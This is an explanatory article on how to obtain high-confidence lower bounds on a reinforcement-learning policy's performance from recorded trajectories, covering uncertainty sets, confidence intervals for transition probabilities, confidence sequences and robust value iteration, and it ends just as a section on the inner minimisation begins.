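# Guaranteeing a policy's performance with high confidence from recorded trajectories when the true environment is unknown

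## What is guaranteed, and what the guarantee means

A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation, such as where a robot drives next or which dose a clinic gives at the next visit. People want to know how well a policy will perform before they use it, but often they have only a log of earlier runs, because trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards, call this the batch or offline setting. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives medical care, agriculture and robotics as examples.

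The aim is to compute a certified value from the recorded trajectories, which is a lower bound on the policy's true performance that has at most a stated probability of being wrong. A low certified value gives the people in charge a reason to collect more data or keep their current policy.

### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels from a start position, through a corridor, to a goal. It reaches the corridor with probability 0.9, and from there it reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Otherwise it crashes, and the run ends.

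This is a tiny Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) lists the parts of an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The robot has four states (start, corridor, goal, crash), and its policy selects the action "drive" in the two states where it can act.

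A trajectory is one recorded run, such as "start, drive, corridor, drive, crash" with a reward of 0 at each step. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Over long horizons, the reward at step *t* is usually multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less. This example has only two steps and needs no discount. Suppose the robot earns 1 on reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Its return is then 1 or 0, and its expected return equals its success probability, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That figure is the policy's nominal performance, meaning its expected return or success probability on the true model, which consists of the transition probabilities that generated the data.

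The analyst doesn't know the true value of 0.81 and has only the recorded frequencies. Suppose the robot happened to leave the start safely in 93% of recorded attempts and the corridor in 92%. The estimated model treats these frequencies as probabilities and gives 0.93 × 0.92, or about 0.86. She cannot tell from this calculation that the figure is too high.

Petrik and Russell assume that she knows the states, actions and rewards, and that each recorded next state is a draw from the true transition probabilities. They assume nothing about the behaviour policy, which chose the actions in the recorded data. The assumption about states fails if, for example, the robot's battery charge affects its chance of crashing and the log omits it, because then no MDP on these four states is the true one.

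### The containment argument

Instead of trusting one estimated model, the analyst uses the data to build an uncertainty set, a set of models that she treats as possible. She then computes the policy's worst performance over the set, its robust value. Write $V^\pi_P$ for the performance of policy $\pi$ on model $P$, $P^*$ for the true model, $D$ for the data and $\mathcal{P}(D)$ for the set. The robust value is

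$$\underline{V}^\pi(D) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(D)} V^\pi_P .$$

Suppose the method of building the set captures the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof that the robust value is then a certified value takes two lines:

1. If $P^*$ lies in $\mathcal{P}(D)$, then $V^\pi_{P^*}$ is one of the numbers over which the minimum runs, so $\underline{V}^\pi(D) \le V^\pi_{P^*}$.
2. The bound therefore holds whenever containment holds, so its probability is at least that of containment, which is at least $1-\delta$.

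For the robot, suppose the data yield the interval from 0.85 to 0.95 for each of the two driving probabilities. An uncertainty set with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability is called an interval MDP. The worst model in it puts both probabilities at 0.85, so the robust value is 0.85 × 0.85, about 0.72. Both intervals contain the true probability, 0.9, so the robust value must lie below the true value, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

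The proof works for a set of models of any shape. Enlarging the set keeps the proof valid but lowers the guaranteed success probability. If every transition probability is given the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the guarantee is that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0, which is true but useless. The only statistical difficulty is ensuring that the set contains the true model often enough.

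Line 1 also holds for every policy at once, because whether the set contains the true environment does not depend on the policy being evaluated. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) build a confidence region from an observation history and search for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. The guarantee therefore still holds for the policy they find. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use the same reasoning for sets in which several transitions depend on shared unknown quantities.

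The converse of line 1 is false, because the lower bound can be valid even when the set does not contain the true model. Suppose the interval for the first step is 0.91 to 0.97, which misses the true 0.9, and the interval for the second is 0.80 to 0.92. The worst case is 0.91 × 0.80, about 0.73, which is still a valid lower bound. Certificates of this kind therefore tend to be wrong less often than their stated error. Petrik and Russell regard this extra protection as waste, because a confidence region gives a guarantee that holds for every policy and every value function simultaneously, while the user needs one only for the policy she will run.

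### Where the method comes from

Operations researchers were already studying MDPs with imprecise probabilities in the 1970s. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, traces the work back to Satia and Lave in 1973 and remarks that they did not discuss how to construct the set of possible models. His report, which *Mathematics of Operations Research* published in 2005, extended dynamic programming, which computes values backwards from later steps to earlier ones, to the worst case over a set of transition probabilities, and took those sets from statistical confidence regions. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently reached much the same results in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of work published in full in 2005. They showed that for well-chosen sets, the worst-case value takes hardly more computation than the ordinary value.

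Reinforcement learning researchers have also used these sets in the opposite way. In model-based interval estimation, a learner builds a confidence set of MDPs and acts as if the most favourable one were true, which leads it towards places it knows little about. *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* (Strehl and Littman, 2005) gave the first theoretical analysis of this method, and *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) gave a fuller one. The containment argument here gives an upper bound, because if the set contains the true model, the best value over the set is at least the true optimum.

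Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from models of them. Its algorithms traditionally assumed exact probabilities (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024, *What Are the Odds?*). Statistical model checking was developed to handle unknown probabilities by sampling, but it was long impractical for MDPs. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) reports that earlier methods would have needed longer than the age of the universe to give guarantees for systems with a handful of states, while its own algorithm often gave reasonably precise answers within minutes.

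The two fields now share most of their mathematics. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) found that the newer algorithms were mainly in artificial intelligence and operations research, while the more mature software, such as PRISM and Storm, was in verification.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The policy achieves at least 0.72 with 95% confidence" can mean quite different things, depending on what "for every" and "with probability" range over and which comes first. Below, $c(D)$ is the certified value.

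**One fixed, unknown model.** This is the claim that the containment argument delivers. For every true model $P^*$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data that $P^*$ generates, performance on that same $P^*$ is at least $c(D)$:

$$\forall P^*:\quad \Pr_{D \sim P^*}\left[\, c(D) \le V^\pi_{P^*} \,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

A guarantee that holds for each policy $\pi$ separately puts "for every $\pi$" in front of the probability. Petrik and Russell's theorem puts it inside the brackets, so the same draw of the data works for all policies at once. If an analyst certifies a hundred policies separately, each with a 5% error probability, as many as five certificates could be false on average, and if she deploys the policy with the highest certified value, she may well pick one of those. With "for every $\pi$" inside the brackets, the chance that any of the hundred certificates is false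 is at most 5%.

**Any change of limited size.** Conditions in use may differ from those in the log. Here the bound must hold on every model $Q$ within some distance $\rho$ of the true one:

$$\forall P^*:\quad \Pr_{D \sim P^*}\left[\, \forall Q \text{ within } \rho \text{ of } P^*:\ c(D) \le V^\pi_Q \,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Suppose a certificate for the robot reads 0.78, which is correct for the fixed model. Then the floor gets wet, both probabilities fall to 0.85, and the probability of success drops to 0.72. To cover this change, the analyst has to deliberately enlarge the uncertainty set by a deployment radius that more data will not shrink. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models this as a contest in which an adversary picks the worst shift between training and deployment. The computation is again a minimum over a set, so the formula alone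 doesn't show whether a certificate covers only the fixed model or also shifts at deployment. That depends on why the set has the size it does. Suilen and colleagues make the related point that an uncertainty set need not represent ignorance that more data would remove.

**Most environments in a population.** Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, consider a drone that meets different weather each day. The environment is now itself a random draw $\theta$ from an unknown distribution, and the violation risk is the probability that a newly drawn environment gives performance below the certified value. The claim has one probability inside another:

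$$\Pr_{\text{samples}}\left[\, \Pr_{\theta}\left( V^\pi_\theta < c \right) \le \varepsilon \,\right] \ge 1-\eta .$$

The outer probability covers the randomness in which environments are sampled and which trajectories are recorded in each, while the inner one covers the next environment. Suppose the robot works in a chain of buildings where nine in ten have the familiar floors, but in the tenth each step succeeds with probability only 0.7. A certified value of 0.75 then has a violation risk of 10%. The robot succeeds only 49% of the time in the tenth building, which is consistent with the certificate because the violation risk allows for such exceptions. A claim about bounded change would hold for every environment within its radius, but would not cover any environment beyond it.

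**Improvement over the policy now in use.** Suilen and colleagues describe safe policy improvement, in which the analyst has a fixed data set and the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that produced it, and wants a policy that does better:

$$\forall P^*:\quad \Pr_{D \sim P^*}\left[\, V^\pi_{P^*} \ge V^{\pi_b}_{P^*} \,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

A guarantee of improvement and a guarantee of absolute performance do not imply each other. A policy that raises the success probability from 0.10 to 0.20 is an improvement, but nobody would want to deploy it. And if the robot's present policy succeeds with probability 0.85 and the new one with probability 0.81, a certified lower bound of 0.72 for the new policy is correct, yet switching to it makes performance worse. The containment argument carries over to improvement if the analyst takes the worst case of the difference $V^\pi_P - V^{\pi_b}_P$ over the set,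 with the same $P$ in both terms.

### What the confidence level is a probability over

The confidence level is one minus the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the certified value is wrong. If a thousand teams each record their own log of the same robot, with the same number of runs, and apply the same method at the 95% level, their certified values will vary. On average, at least 950 of those values will be at or below the true value of 0.81.

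A team with only one log cannot tell whether its guaranteed value is right. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a coin that shows 400 heads in 1,000 tosses. The bias probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but the tosses may have been unusual, and "we can never be certain". Once the log is fixed, the team's value is either right or wrong, and the 95% means that the method gives a correct value at least 95% of the time. The method includes everything the team did, so if it tried three constructions, each with a 5% chance of error, and reported the highest value, its chance of error could be as large as 15%.

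Many readers would prefer to be told that, given this log, true performance exceeds the bound with 95% probability. That is a Bayesian credible statement. Petrik and Russell explain that a frequentist guarantee treats the true model as fixed and the data as random, while a Bayesian one does the reverse. The Bayesian statement requires a prior, which is a distribution over models that the analyst adopts before seeing any data.

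With little data, a credible bound can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the robot's true success rate is exactly 0.9 and it clears the corridor in 9 of 10 attempts. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the true rate is below 0.9 is about 70%. An engineer confident in the machine might start instead from a Beta(99, 1) prior, which has mean 0.99, and the same data would then give a probability of about 1 in 7,400. Her 95% credible lower bound is therefore above the true rate. If the robot's true rate were drawn at random from her prior, such bounds would be right 95% of the time on average. They have no such guarantee if the prior is wrong, whereas the frequentist guarantee holds for every true model.

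Neither statement describes how much single runs vary. Even if an analyst knew both driving probabilities exactly, the robot would still crash in 19% of its deliveries and would succeed ten times in a row only about 12% of the time. The literature calls this randomness aleatoric and ignorance of the probabilities epistemic. More data reduce only the epistemic part. The certificate bounds an average, so a certificate of 0.72 at 95% confidence does not mean that 95% of runs will go well. For a policy with a numerical return, it likewise does not mean that 95% of runs will return more than the bound. An analyst who worries about bad individual runs can instead certify another quantity, such as the probability that a run's return stays above some threshold. That probability is the expected value of a reward that is 1 when a run clears the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the two-line proof applies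 unchanged.

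## Turning trajectories into a set of plausible models

The containment argument requires a set of models that includes the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. To build such a set, analysts usually cut the trajectories into single steps, count them, and put an interval around each frequency. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues describe the standard procedure:

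1. For each state $s$ and action $a$, count the visits $N(s,a)$, meaning the number of times a recorded run took $a$ in $s$.
2. For each next state $s'$, count how many of those visits led there, $N(s,a,s')$.
3. Divide to get the frequency $\hat p = N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$.
4. Give each unknown transition a share $\gamma$ of the total permitted error $\delta$.
5. Put around $\hat p$ an interval that misses the true probability with chance at most $\gamma$.

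The uncertainty set then contains every model whose transition probabilities all lie in their intervals and sum to 1 for each state and action.

Suppose the robot's log holds 200 runs, of which 182 reached the corridor and 164 reached the goal. The start has 200 visits, and the frequency of moving from it to the corridor is 182/200 = 0.91. The corridor has only 182 visits, because the other 18 runs crashed before reaching it, and the frequency of moving from it to the goal is 164/182, about 0.90. In most logs, states that come late in a run, or that the behaviour policy tended to avoid, have fewer visits and therefore wider intervals.

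### Dividing the permitted error

The set excludes the true model if even one interval is wrong. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of $m$ intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, even if the intervals are dependent. Allowing each interval an error probability of $\gamma = \delta/m$ therefore keeps the probability of excluding the true model at most $\delta$.

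The width of the intervals depends on what the analyst counts in $m$. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the allowed error by the number of states times actions times states, which for the robot is 4 × 1 × 4 = 16. At 95% overall confidence, each share is about 0.003, and the simplest interval (Hoeffding's, below) has a half-width of 0.127 at the start. Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, count only transitions whose probability is neither 0 nor 1. The robot has four of those, which reduces the half-width to 0.113. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that if an action has just two possible outcomes, one interval determines both probabilities, because they sum to 1. The robot then has only two unknown numbers, each with a share of 0.025, and the half-width is 0.105. This doesn't work for three outcomes, because the error in the last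 probability would be the sum of the errors in the others.

Dividing the error remains practical for large models, because the width of an interval grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $m$. Hoeffding's interval is 1.7 times as wide as a single 95% interval on the same number of visits when the analyst divides the error among a thousand transitions, and 2.2 times as wide when she divides it among a million. The shares can be unequal, but she has to fix them before she looks at the outcomes. If she divides the error only among the transitions that appear in the log, the union bound no longer applies.

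Meggendorfer and colleagues also suggest treating the estimates for different state-action pairs as independent and multiplying their confidence levels. For the robot, this raises each share from 0.025 to 0.0253. In their tests, it saved about 1% of the data. Independence is doubtful for trajectories, because outcomes in one state affect how often a run visits another, so adding the error probabilities is the better choice.

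### Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and Wilson

Each of these methods takes $n$ visits, of which $k$ led to the successor in question, and returns an interval for the true probability $p$. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. An analyst can compute it by hand and can easily turn it around to find how many visits a given width needs. Its weakness is that the width ignores $\hat p$. Outcomes vary much less when $p$ is near 0 or 1 than when it is near one half, and Hoeffding's formula makes no use of this. (The formula is short but still worth checking in any certificate: the published version of Suilen and colleagues' paper had a wrong half-width, which they later corrected.)

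The Clopper–Pearson interval works from the binomial distribution itself. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which seeing $k$ or more successes would have probability exactly $\gamma/2$, and its upper end is the value at which seeing $k$ or fewer would. In terms of quantiles of the beta distribution, the interval is

$$\left[\, B_{\gamma/2}(k,\; n-k+1),\;\; B_{1-\gamma/2}(k+1,\; n-k) \,\right],$$

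with a lower end of 0 if $k=0$ and an upper end of 1 if $k=n$. For every true $p$ and every fixed $n$, it misses with probability at most $\gamma$. Statisticians call it "exact", although it usually misses less often than it may, because counts are whole numbers.

The Wilson interval starts from the normal approximation. With a continuity correction, which widens it to allow for whole-number counts, its ends are

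$$\frac{2n\hat p + z^2 \mp 1 \mp z\sqrt{z^2 - \tfrac{1}{n} + 4n\hat p(1-\hat p) \pm (4\hat p - 2)}}{2(n+z^2)},$$

where the upper signs give the lower end and $z$ is the $1-\gamma/2$ quantile of the standard normal distribution. Meggendorfer and colleagues found it slightly narrower than Clopper–Pearson when $\hat p$ is near one half and slightly wider near 0 and 1. The uncorrected version isn't suitable for a certificate, because its coverage (the probability that it contains the true value) reaches the stated level only on average over $p$. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the coverage of a nominal 95% Wilson interval fell as low as 0.89, with 11 samples and a true probability of 0.95.

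For the robot, with a share of 0.025 for each step, the intervals are:

| Method | Start to corridor (182 of 200) | Corridor to goal (164 of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.805 to 1 | 0.791 to 1 |
| Wilson, corrected | 0.851 to 0.948 | 0.837 to 0.943 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.854 to 0.950 | 0.840 to 0.945 |

All the intervals contain the true value, 0.9. Hoeffding's half-widths are 0.105 and 0.110, so its upper bounds exceed 1 and are uninformative. Clopper–Pearson raises both lower bounds by about 0.05 with the same data and confidence level.

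### The Weissman L1 ball

All these intervals treat each successor separately. Weissman's inequality instead bounds the whole distribution of next states at once. For an action with $k$ possible successors (here $k$ is no longer a count of successes), with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\sum_{s'} \left| P(s') - \hat P(s') \right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left((2^k-2)/\gamma\right)}{n}} .$$

The sum on the left is the L1 distance, and the distributions that satisfy the inequality form a ball around the observed frequencies. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that with two successors, this ball is the same set as Hoeffding's interval.

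With more successors, which set is better depends on how the policy's chance of success varies among them. Suppose an action has ten possible successors, each seen 20 times in 200 visits, and the permitted error for the action as a whole is 0.025. If the policy is sure to succeed from five of them and sure to fail from the other five, its estimated chance of success is 0.5. The worst case is 0.34 over the L1 ball and 0 over ten Hoeffding intervals. Over ten Clopper–Pearson intervals it is 0.23, because the probabilities of all five good successors can be at their lower bounds at once. If only one of the ten successors leads to success, its Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.05, while the L1 ball allows its probability to be 0.

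The radius of the ball also grows with the number of successors. At 200 visits, it is 0.33 for ten successors and 0.62 for fifty. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate transitions one at a time, after rewriting the model where possible so that each action has few outcomes.

### Wilson intervals at extreme confidence

Meggendorfer and colleagues state as a theorem that the corrected Wilson interval, like the other two, misses the true $p$ with probability at most $\gamma$, whatever $p$ is. A short calculation shows that this is false for the corrected Wilson interval when $\gamma$ is very small.

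With 1 success in 20 visits and a permitted error of $10^{-6}$, $z$ is about 4.89 and the corrected Wilson lower bound is 0.0005. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound solves $1-(1-p)^{20} = 5\times 10^{-7}$, which gives $2.5\times 10^{-8}$, 20,000 times smaller. If the true probability is 0.0001, at least one success occurs in 20 visits with probability $1 - 0.9999^{20}$, about 0.2%. Whenever that happens, the Wilson interval lies entirely above the true probability, so it misses about 2,000 times as often as permitted.

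The fault is negligible at ordinary confidence levels. With a permitted error of 5%, the same calculation gives a worst miss rate of 5.1%. But dividing the error budget makes $\gamma$ tiny. An overall error of 1% split evenly over 10,000 transitions leaves $10^{-6}$ for each. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer and colleagues use corrected Wilson intervals with a permitted error of $10^{-4}$ for a whole model, and their drone model has 86,912 transitions. They pool transitions known to have the same probability, so the permitted error for each interval is larger than an even split over all transitions would give. But even with a permitted error of $10^{-4}$ for a single transition, the miss rate after 20 visits can reach 1.5%. With more data, the fault persists but affects rarer transitions.

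An interval that overstates the probability of a rare event can make the certificate too high when success depends on that event and the policy gets many attempts at it. If the robot could retry a step 1,000 times, a lower bound of 0.0005 per attempt would certify a 39% chance of eventual success, while a true probability of 0.0001 would give less than 10%. If the rare event is a crash, overstating its probability only makes the certificate more cautious. Either method will do for the robot's log, where the shares are 0.025 and the frequencies are near 0.9. In a large model, the analyst should use Clopper–Pearson, which takes almost no extra computation.

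### How much data the better methods save

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured the savings on eight models from the benchmark suite of the PRISM model checker and a model of a Mars rover. Their baseline split the error evenly over all transitions and applied Hoeffding's inequality. They first compared how many samples each method needs in the worst case to estimate every transition probability to a given precision. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with either Clopper–Pearson or corrected Wilson intervals cut the number by a factor of about 1.3 on average and at most 1.44. Also using known structure in the model, such as actions with two outcomes and chains of steps that can be treated as one, raised the average factor to 1.75.

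Using the goal as well gave far larger gains. Once a run reaches a state where success is certain or impossible, the remaining transition probabilities cannot affect the answer, so the analyst needn't estimate them or assign them any of the allowed error probability. The factor then averaged 91 but ranged from 1.6 to 1,579 across the models.

In a second experiment, they gave the baseline a fixed set of samples and looked for the smallest subset from which their own methods could bound the probability of reaching the goal as tightly. Their methods needed fewer samples by a factor of 2 to 134 across nine models, and by a factor of more than 10 on six of them. The largest reduction, from 61,140 samples to 455, was on a model of a network protocol. On three of the nine models, however, the interval to be matched was more than 0.5 wide, which would be of little use. The combined methods used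 Wilson intervals, but Clopper–Pearson needed almost the same number of samples in the first experiment, so the savings do not depend on the flaw in Wilson intervals.

### When the number of visits depends on the outcomes

All the formulas above assume that the number of visits $n$ is fixed before any outcome is observed. In a log of trajectories, $n$ is random and can depend on the outcomes being counted.

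Consider a robot that waits at a door and leaves with probability 0.5 at each step. In a single run it spends $T$ steps there and leaves on the last one, so the estimated probability of leaving is $1/T$. Half the time the robot leaves at once and the estimate is 1. On average the estimate is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac12\right)^t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

well above the true 0.5. The run stops collecting data about the door at the moment the robot leaves, so it always ends on a success. Pooling 100 runs brings the average estimate down to about 0.5025.

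An interval can be valid even when the observed frequency is biased. At the door, Clopper–Pearson intervals still miss no more often than they should, because the hundredth departure comes within $n$ steps exactly when $n$ steps contain at least a hundred departures. Intervals fail when whoever was acting reacted to the results. Suppose a driver tries a new route that works 70% of the time. He stops if his first ten attempts all succeed, and otherwise makes ten more. An analyst later computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound with a permitted error of 5%. The probability that this bound exceeds 0.7 is 2.8% if the driver always makes ten attempts, 3.5% if he always makes twenty, and 5.3% under his rule.

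The excess is small here because the driver had only one chance to stop. Kueffner and colleagues prove that with unlimited chances, and a small enough permitted error, the usual kinds of interval will miss at some count with probability 1 for some true probabilities. An analyst can cause the same problem by stopping data collection once the result looks good. But a log from a learning algorithm, or from operators who dropped actions that disappointed them, can have this problem even if the analyst does nothing wrong.

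To separate the outcomes from the counts, we can imagine an endless tape for each state and action, filled in advance with independent draws of the next state. Whenever a run takes that action in that state, the next entry on the tape determines where it goes. Trajectories generated this way have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so we can treat the outcomes logged in the first $n$ visits as the first $n$ entries on the tape. For any $n$ chosen in advance, those entries are independent draws and the ordinary formulas apply. Suilen and colleagues use the Markov property to justify splitting their trajectories into independent experiments, and cite Strehl and Littman's 2008 paper for the argument. The Markov property justifies the tape, but the number of entries read may still depend on their values.

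Several repairs follow from this picture.

**Using only each run's first visit to a state gives independent outcomes**, given which runs reached the state, because whether a run gets there is settled before the outcome. This requires that the number of runs was fixed beforehand and that the behaviour policy did not change between runs in response to results. The robot enters its corridor at most once per run, so under those conditions the Clopper–Pearson figures in the table are valid as they stand.

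**The analyst can fix the sample size before reading the log.** For example, she might decide to use only the first 150 visits. If there are fewer than 150, she falls back on the interval from 0 to 1. This works for any behaviour policy, but it wastes data.

**The analyst can make the interval valid at every count.** An interval that covers the truth at all counts also covers it at whichever count the log reaches. A crude way to get one is another union bound, this time over the counts. The corridor can have at most 200 visits in 200 runs, so the analyst can divide the corridor's error allowance of 0.025 by 200, which lowers the Hoeffding lower bound from 0.791 to 0.738. If the number of visits has no cap, she can allow an error of $6\gamma/(\pi^2 n^2)$ at count $n$, because these errors sum to $\gamma$ over all $n$. The lower bound is then 0.696.

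One can use a **confidence sequence**, a series of intervals, one for each count, that with probability at least $1-\gamma$ all contain the true value. Statisticians also call such bounds time-uniform. A confidence sequence avoids dividing the error probability among the counts as if they were separate experiments, which is wasteful because neighbouring counts share nearly all their data.

One construction that Kueffner and colleagues use rests on a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the true probability is $q$ and bets on each successive outcome at odds that would be fair if it were. If $q$ is indeed the truth, she cannot expect to gain, and by a result called Ville's inequality the chance that her money ever grows to $1/\gamma$ times her starting stake is at most $\gamma$. If she spreads her initial bets evenly over all alternatives to $q$, then after $k$ successes in $n$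 visits her stake has grown by the factor

$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k (1-u)^{n-k}\, du}{q^k (1-q)^{n-k}} .$$

The interval contains every $q$ for which this factor is at most $1/\gamma$. For the corridor, with 164 successes in 182 visits and $1/\gamma = 40$, it runs from 0.802 to 0.962. The lower bound holds however the counts came about, and it is still higher than the 0.791 that Hoeffding gives for a fixed count. This extra protection makes it about 0.04 lower than Clopper–Pearson's 0.840.

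Kueffner and colleagues tested such confidence sequences on random distributions with 2 and 50 successors and up to 100,000 samples. They compared them with a Clopper–Pearson interval that used all its permitted error at one sample count, and the sequences lost little precision. One version applies the betting argument to the whole distribution of next states, so it does not have to divide the error among successors. It was sometimes tighter than the Clopper–Pearson interval. A confidence sequence is therefore a sensible default for a log of unknown origin.

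### Unvisited pairs and unseen successors

If the log never shows action $a$ in state $s$, the data contain no information about where it leads. Schnitzer and colleagues then give every possible next state the probability interval from 0 to 1. These intervals always contain the true probabilities, and they don't weaken the guarantee if the policy being evaluated never takes $a$ in $s$. If the policy does take it, the worst-case model sends every such visit to the worst available state.

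A successor that never appears among many visits is a milder case. Suppose the analyst worries that the robot might get stuck at the start instead of driving on or crashing. With 0 cases in 200 visits and a permitted error of 0.025, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 0.022, so she can't rule out it happening once in fifty attempts. She can add one extra outcome to the model, "anything other than the corridor or a crash", with a value of zero, as long as she defines it before reading the log. The robot's certificate wouldn't change, because it depends only on the lower bound for reaching the corridor.

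Many methods avoid the issue by assuming that the analyst knows which successor states are possible but not their probabilities. Verification researchers call this the grey-box setting. The analyst can then assign probability 0 to impossible successors and probability 1 to a successor that is the only one possible. The assumption also justifies the shortcut for actions with two outcomes.

An assumption like this is necessary if runs have no time limit. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually succeeding is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and we can't tell which from any finite number of tails. A deadline or a discount factor removes this difficulty, because an outcome with very small probability can then change the value only slightly.

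A weaker assumption is that every possible transition has at least some known probability $p_{\min}$. Once the lower bounds of the successors already seen add up to $1-p_{\min}$ or more, there can be no other successor. At the robot's start, the Clopper–Pearson lower bounds are 0.854 for the corridor and 0.050 for a crash, which leaves at most 0.096 for any other outcome. If the analyst knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, she can conclude that there is no third. Kueffner and colleagues set aside part of the permitted error, for example half, for this step.

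One practice that relies on knowing the successors can invalidate a certificate. The interval for a possible but rare transition often starts at 0, so the worst model may omit the transition. This makes the computation much harder for some goals, so software replaces the 0 with a small positive number $\varepsilon$. Schnitzer and colleagues build their intervals this way in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, as do Suilen and colleagues, who add that $\varepsilon$ need not be smaller than the smallest true probability. But if a transition's true probability is below $\varepsilon$, the interval always excludes it, and Suilen and colleagues' proposition that the true model lies in the set with probability at least $1-\gamma$ fails.

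Whether this matters depends on the goal. Suppose the robot waits for a lift that arrives with some unknown probability at each step, and the log contains no data on the lift. With no time limit, the lift eventually comes if that probability is positive, so a wrong $\varepsilon$ does no harm. But suppose the limit is 10,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. In the worst model in the set, the lift arrives in time with probability $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, about 0.63. If the true probability per step is one in a million, the real figure is about 0.01. The certified 0.63 comes entirely from a constant in the software. If the lift is out of service, the assumed successor does not exist, and even the certificate without a time limit is 1 when the true probability is 0.

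The safe choice for $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound that the analyst can defend on other grounds, such as a manufacturer's specification. Without one, she should keep the 0. Schnitzer and colleagues note in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that for objectives such as the probability of reaching a goal, the usual worst-case computation handles intervals starting at 0 directly. They mention the small positive number only as an option for more general objectives, when the successors are known.

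## Computing the worst case over the plausible models

An interval contains infinitely many probabilities, so the analyst cannot find the worst model by trying them all. In the robot example she can see which model is worst, because lowering either driving probability lowers the chance of success. With thousands of states she needs a procedure, and can use a form of dynamic programming that treats each state separately.

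### The robust Bellman recursion

Suppose first that the analyst knows the transition probabilities $P$. The value $V^\pi_P(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. It equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state where that step leads:

$$V^\pi_P(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi_P(s') \,\right],$$

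where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy selects $a$ in $s$. This is the Bellman equation.

For the worst case, imagine an adversary who picks the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set and wants the return to be as low as possible. If $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of next-state distributions available for action $a$ in state $s$, the equation becomes

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \,\right].$$

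Grand-Clément proves that with a discount factor below 1 this equation has exactly one solution, and that the solution is the policy's robust value from every starting state at once. The argument has two steps:

1. Every model in the set gives at least $v$. Take any such model $P$ and put $v$ into the right-hand side of its ordinary Bellman equation. The result is at least $v$, because $v$ came from the minimum. Repeating this never takes the result below $v$, and the repetition converges to $V^\pi_P$.
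2. Some model in the set gives exactly $v$. For each state and action, take the distribution that attains the minimum, and assemble these into one model. Then $v$ solves that model's ordinary Bellman equation, so $v$ is its value.

To find the best policy instead of judging a given one, the analyst replaces the average over actions by a maximum:

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \,\right].$$

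Suppose the robot could also creep through the corridor, and creeping worked in 95% of recorded attempts, but there were so few attempts that its lower bound is 0.62. Taking the maximum of the lower bounds then means choosing driving, whose lower bound is 0.791, even though creeping had a higher recorded success rate.

Value iteration solves either equation by starting from a guess, usually $v = 0$, and repeatedly substituting the current $v$ into the right-hand side. Each sweep multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\gamma$. The robot's runs last only two steps, so a single backward pass is enough. With the Hoeffding intervals, the worst value of the corridor is 0.791, and the worst value of the start is 0.805 × 0.791, or about 0.637. With at least 95% confidence, therefore, the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.637. The true probability is 0.81. Clopper–Pearson intervals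 on the same log raise the bound to 0.854 × 0.840, or about 0.717.

(She should round such a figure down. Here 0.637 is safe, because the lower bounds before rounding multiply to 0.6373.)

### Solving the inner minimisation

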